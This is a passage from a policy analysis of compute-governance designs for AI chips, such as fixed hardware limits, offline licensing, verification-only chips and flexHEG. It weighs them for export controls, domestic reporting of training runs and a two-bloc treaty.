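The drawback is that the minimum allows more every year. Sixty-four H100s can perform about 6.4 × 10^23 operations in two months at full speed. If methods improve threefold a year at every scale, after five years that will accomplish as much as about 1.6 × 10^26 operations do today, or 1.2 × 10^25 if they improve 1.8 times a year. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) models the demand side. As reproducing a capability becomes cheaper, more people have reason to acquire it, and demand rises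 further above the level of access that a regime will tolerate.

Petrie and colleagues accept small clusters because determined people can always find some ungoverned computing, so restricting small clusters would be mostly futile. This is a good reason if the rules are meant for frontier models, but a weaker one if they are meant to keep a fixed dangerous capability out of reach, because guaranteeing small clusters would give many more people the means to reach it. A regulator can lower the guaranteed minimum in each new generation of chips, but not on chips already sold.

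### The designs compared

The table compares these designs with the fixed hardware limit and full flexHEG. Buyers must trust the designer and the factory under every design, so the fourth column lists only the other parties they must trust.

| Design | Follows algorithmic progress? | Could it serve a later treaty? | Whom else the buyer must trust | What must be built |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed hardware limit | No | Only a treaty that happens to want that limit | Nobody | Very little for a speed cap; more for a fixed set |
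| New limit each generation | For new sales only | Only for future production | Nobody, for a chip already bought | Very little, plus regular reviews |
| One changeable number | Yes, while the quantity still matters | Yes, if the treaty limits that quantity | Whoever signs new numbers | A meter, protected memory and a signature check |
| Offline licensing | Yes, if the issuer learns what owners are doing | Only if the states agree on issuers and the chip accepts their keys | The issuer, at every renewal | Firmware in about a year; stronger hardware in two to four |
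| Verification-only chip | Yes, if the records cover the new rule | Yes, if rivals trust the design | Whoever receives the records | Keys, meters and recording software; protection against tampering |
| Guaranteed minimum, added to another design | No; the minimum becomes more capable | Yes, as protection for members | Fewer people, since the worst case is known | A check on cluster size, in permanent code that has to be right first time |
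| Full flexHEG | Yes, once the approvers agree | Yes, for the widest range of treaties | Every future approver, unless the buyer has a veto | A guarantee processor, an enclosure and extensive software |

The best choice among these designs depends on who owns the chips and how soon the rule has to work.

### An export to a distrusted buyer within a year

A year is too short to develop new hardware, so the seller can choose only among slower chips, small fixed sets and firmware controls. The setting is openly adversarial, because the buyer will have the chips in its own building and may not care about being caught. Petrie acknowledges that his firmware design is vulnerable to physical attack, though he thinks an attack might be expensive and hard to repeat on thousands of chips. CNAS recommends early firmware licences only as an extra precaution on exports that are already planned.

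Comparing the H20 with a licensed H100 gives a rough estimate of how reliable a licence would have to be. An H20 has about 15 percent of the H100's TPP, the measure of arithmetic speed in the export rules. If relations break down, a buyer with H20s keeps that 15 percent, while a buyer with licensed H100s keeps nothing if the licences hold and full speed if it has found a workaround for all its chips. On average, the licensed H100s leave the buyer with less only if the chance of such a workaround is below about 15 percent. Even then, the buyer has had the H100's full speed until the licences stopped.

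The fixed limit is therefore the better choice, with licensing as an optional second layer. It is also easier to sell to suspicious buyers, and Chinese officials have already questioned Nvidia about hidden controls in the H20. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips sold to China in the three months to October 2026, so there is still demand for chips that Washington allows.

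The answer would change if the seller had good evidence that the chance of a general break was well below 15 percent, because it could then offer faster chips than a fixed limit would allow. Getting that evidence would take months of attacks on the licence by independent experts, and probably surprise inspections as well. Rehman criticises the Chip Security Act because one of its options requires only "periodic" audits, and an owner who knows when the inspectors are coming can move the evidence.

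### A domestic reporting rule for large training runs

Suppose a government wants developers to report any training run above 10^25 operations. The developers are large companies with offices, employees and bank accounts in the country, so this is close to a minimally adversarial setting. A verification-only design with the threshold written into law fits best. The first version needs no new chips, because companies can calculate their totals and the regulator can check them against cloud records and invoices. Later versions can add signed counts from the chips where these would save a company from handing over more detailed records.

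Putting the threshold on the chips would add little, because the government can already demand the reports it would produce. The government would also need a system for signing new thresholds and would have to protect its keys. Licensing would let officials halt every customer's work, which is far more power than a reporting rule requires.

Signed counts have gaps. O'Gara and colleagues note that a developer could split its work among several cloud companies, or add irrelevant calculations to disguise it. A domestic regulator can ask all the cloud companies about the same customer, and the threat of prosecution makes up for much of what the counts miss.

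Licences for large clusters would make sense if one forbidden run could do serious harm before a court could act, because the government would then want to stop the run rather than learn about it afterwards. Small clusters could keep a guaranteed minimum of computing power without a licence, so most users would never need to apply.

### A treaty between two blocs in about five years

If work starts now, five years is about long enough to put new hardware into many chips, unless integration takes as long as Petrie and Aarne fear. The treaty's terms are unknown, so a numerical limit fixed today would probably be wrong, and both blocs would have the skill to attack the chips.

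Offline licensing doesn't work well with only two blocs. If both must sign, either can shut down the other's data centres, and if one signature is enough, each can license whatever it likes. The blocs could try to monitor each other's licences instead, but Petrie and colleagues point out that proving nobody issued a licence is technically harder than proving somebody did. A guaranteed minimum would make a shutdown less severe but wouldn't remove the threat.

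A better choice is the modest version of flexHEG that Petrie and colleagues settled on, in which chips only report and owners can decline updates. Updates can still add new kinds of proof, and a bloc's next signed record would show whether it had refused an update. The blocs would have to examine the design together and arrange inspections, and they should start both before agreeing on any limits.

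The answer would change if a short burst of forbidden work could win a decisive advantage, the one situation that Aarne and Petrie think favours a ruleset. The blocs would then need the full flexHEG design, with a casing that disables the chip and a veto for each bloc over updates. Before installing the chips, they would have to decide whether they might need that casing.
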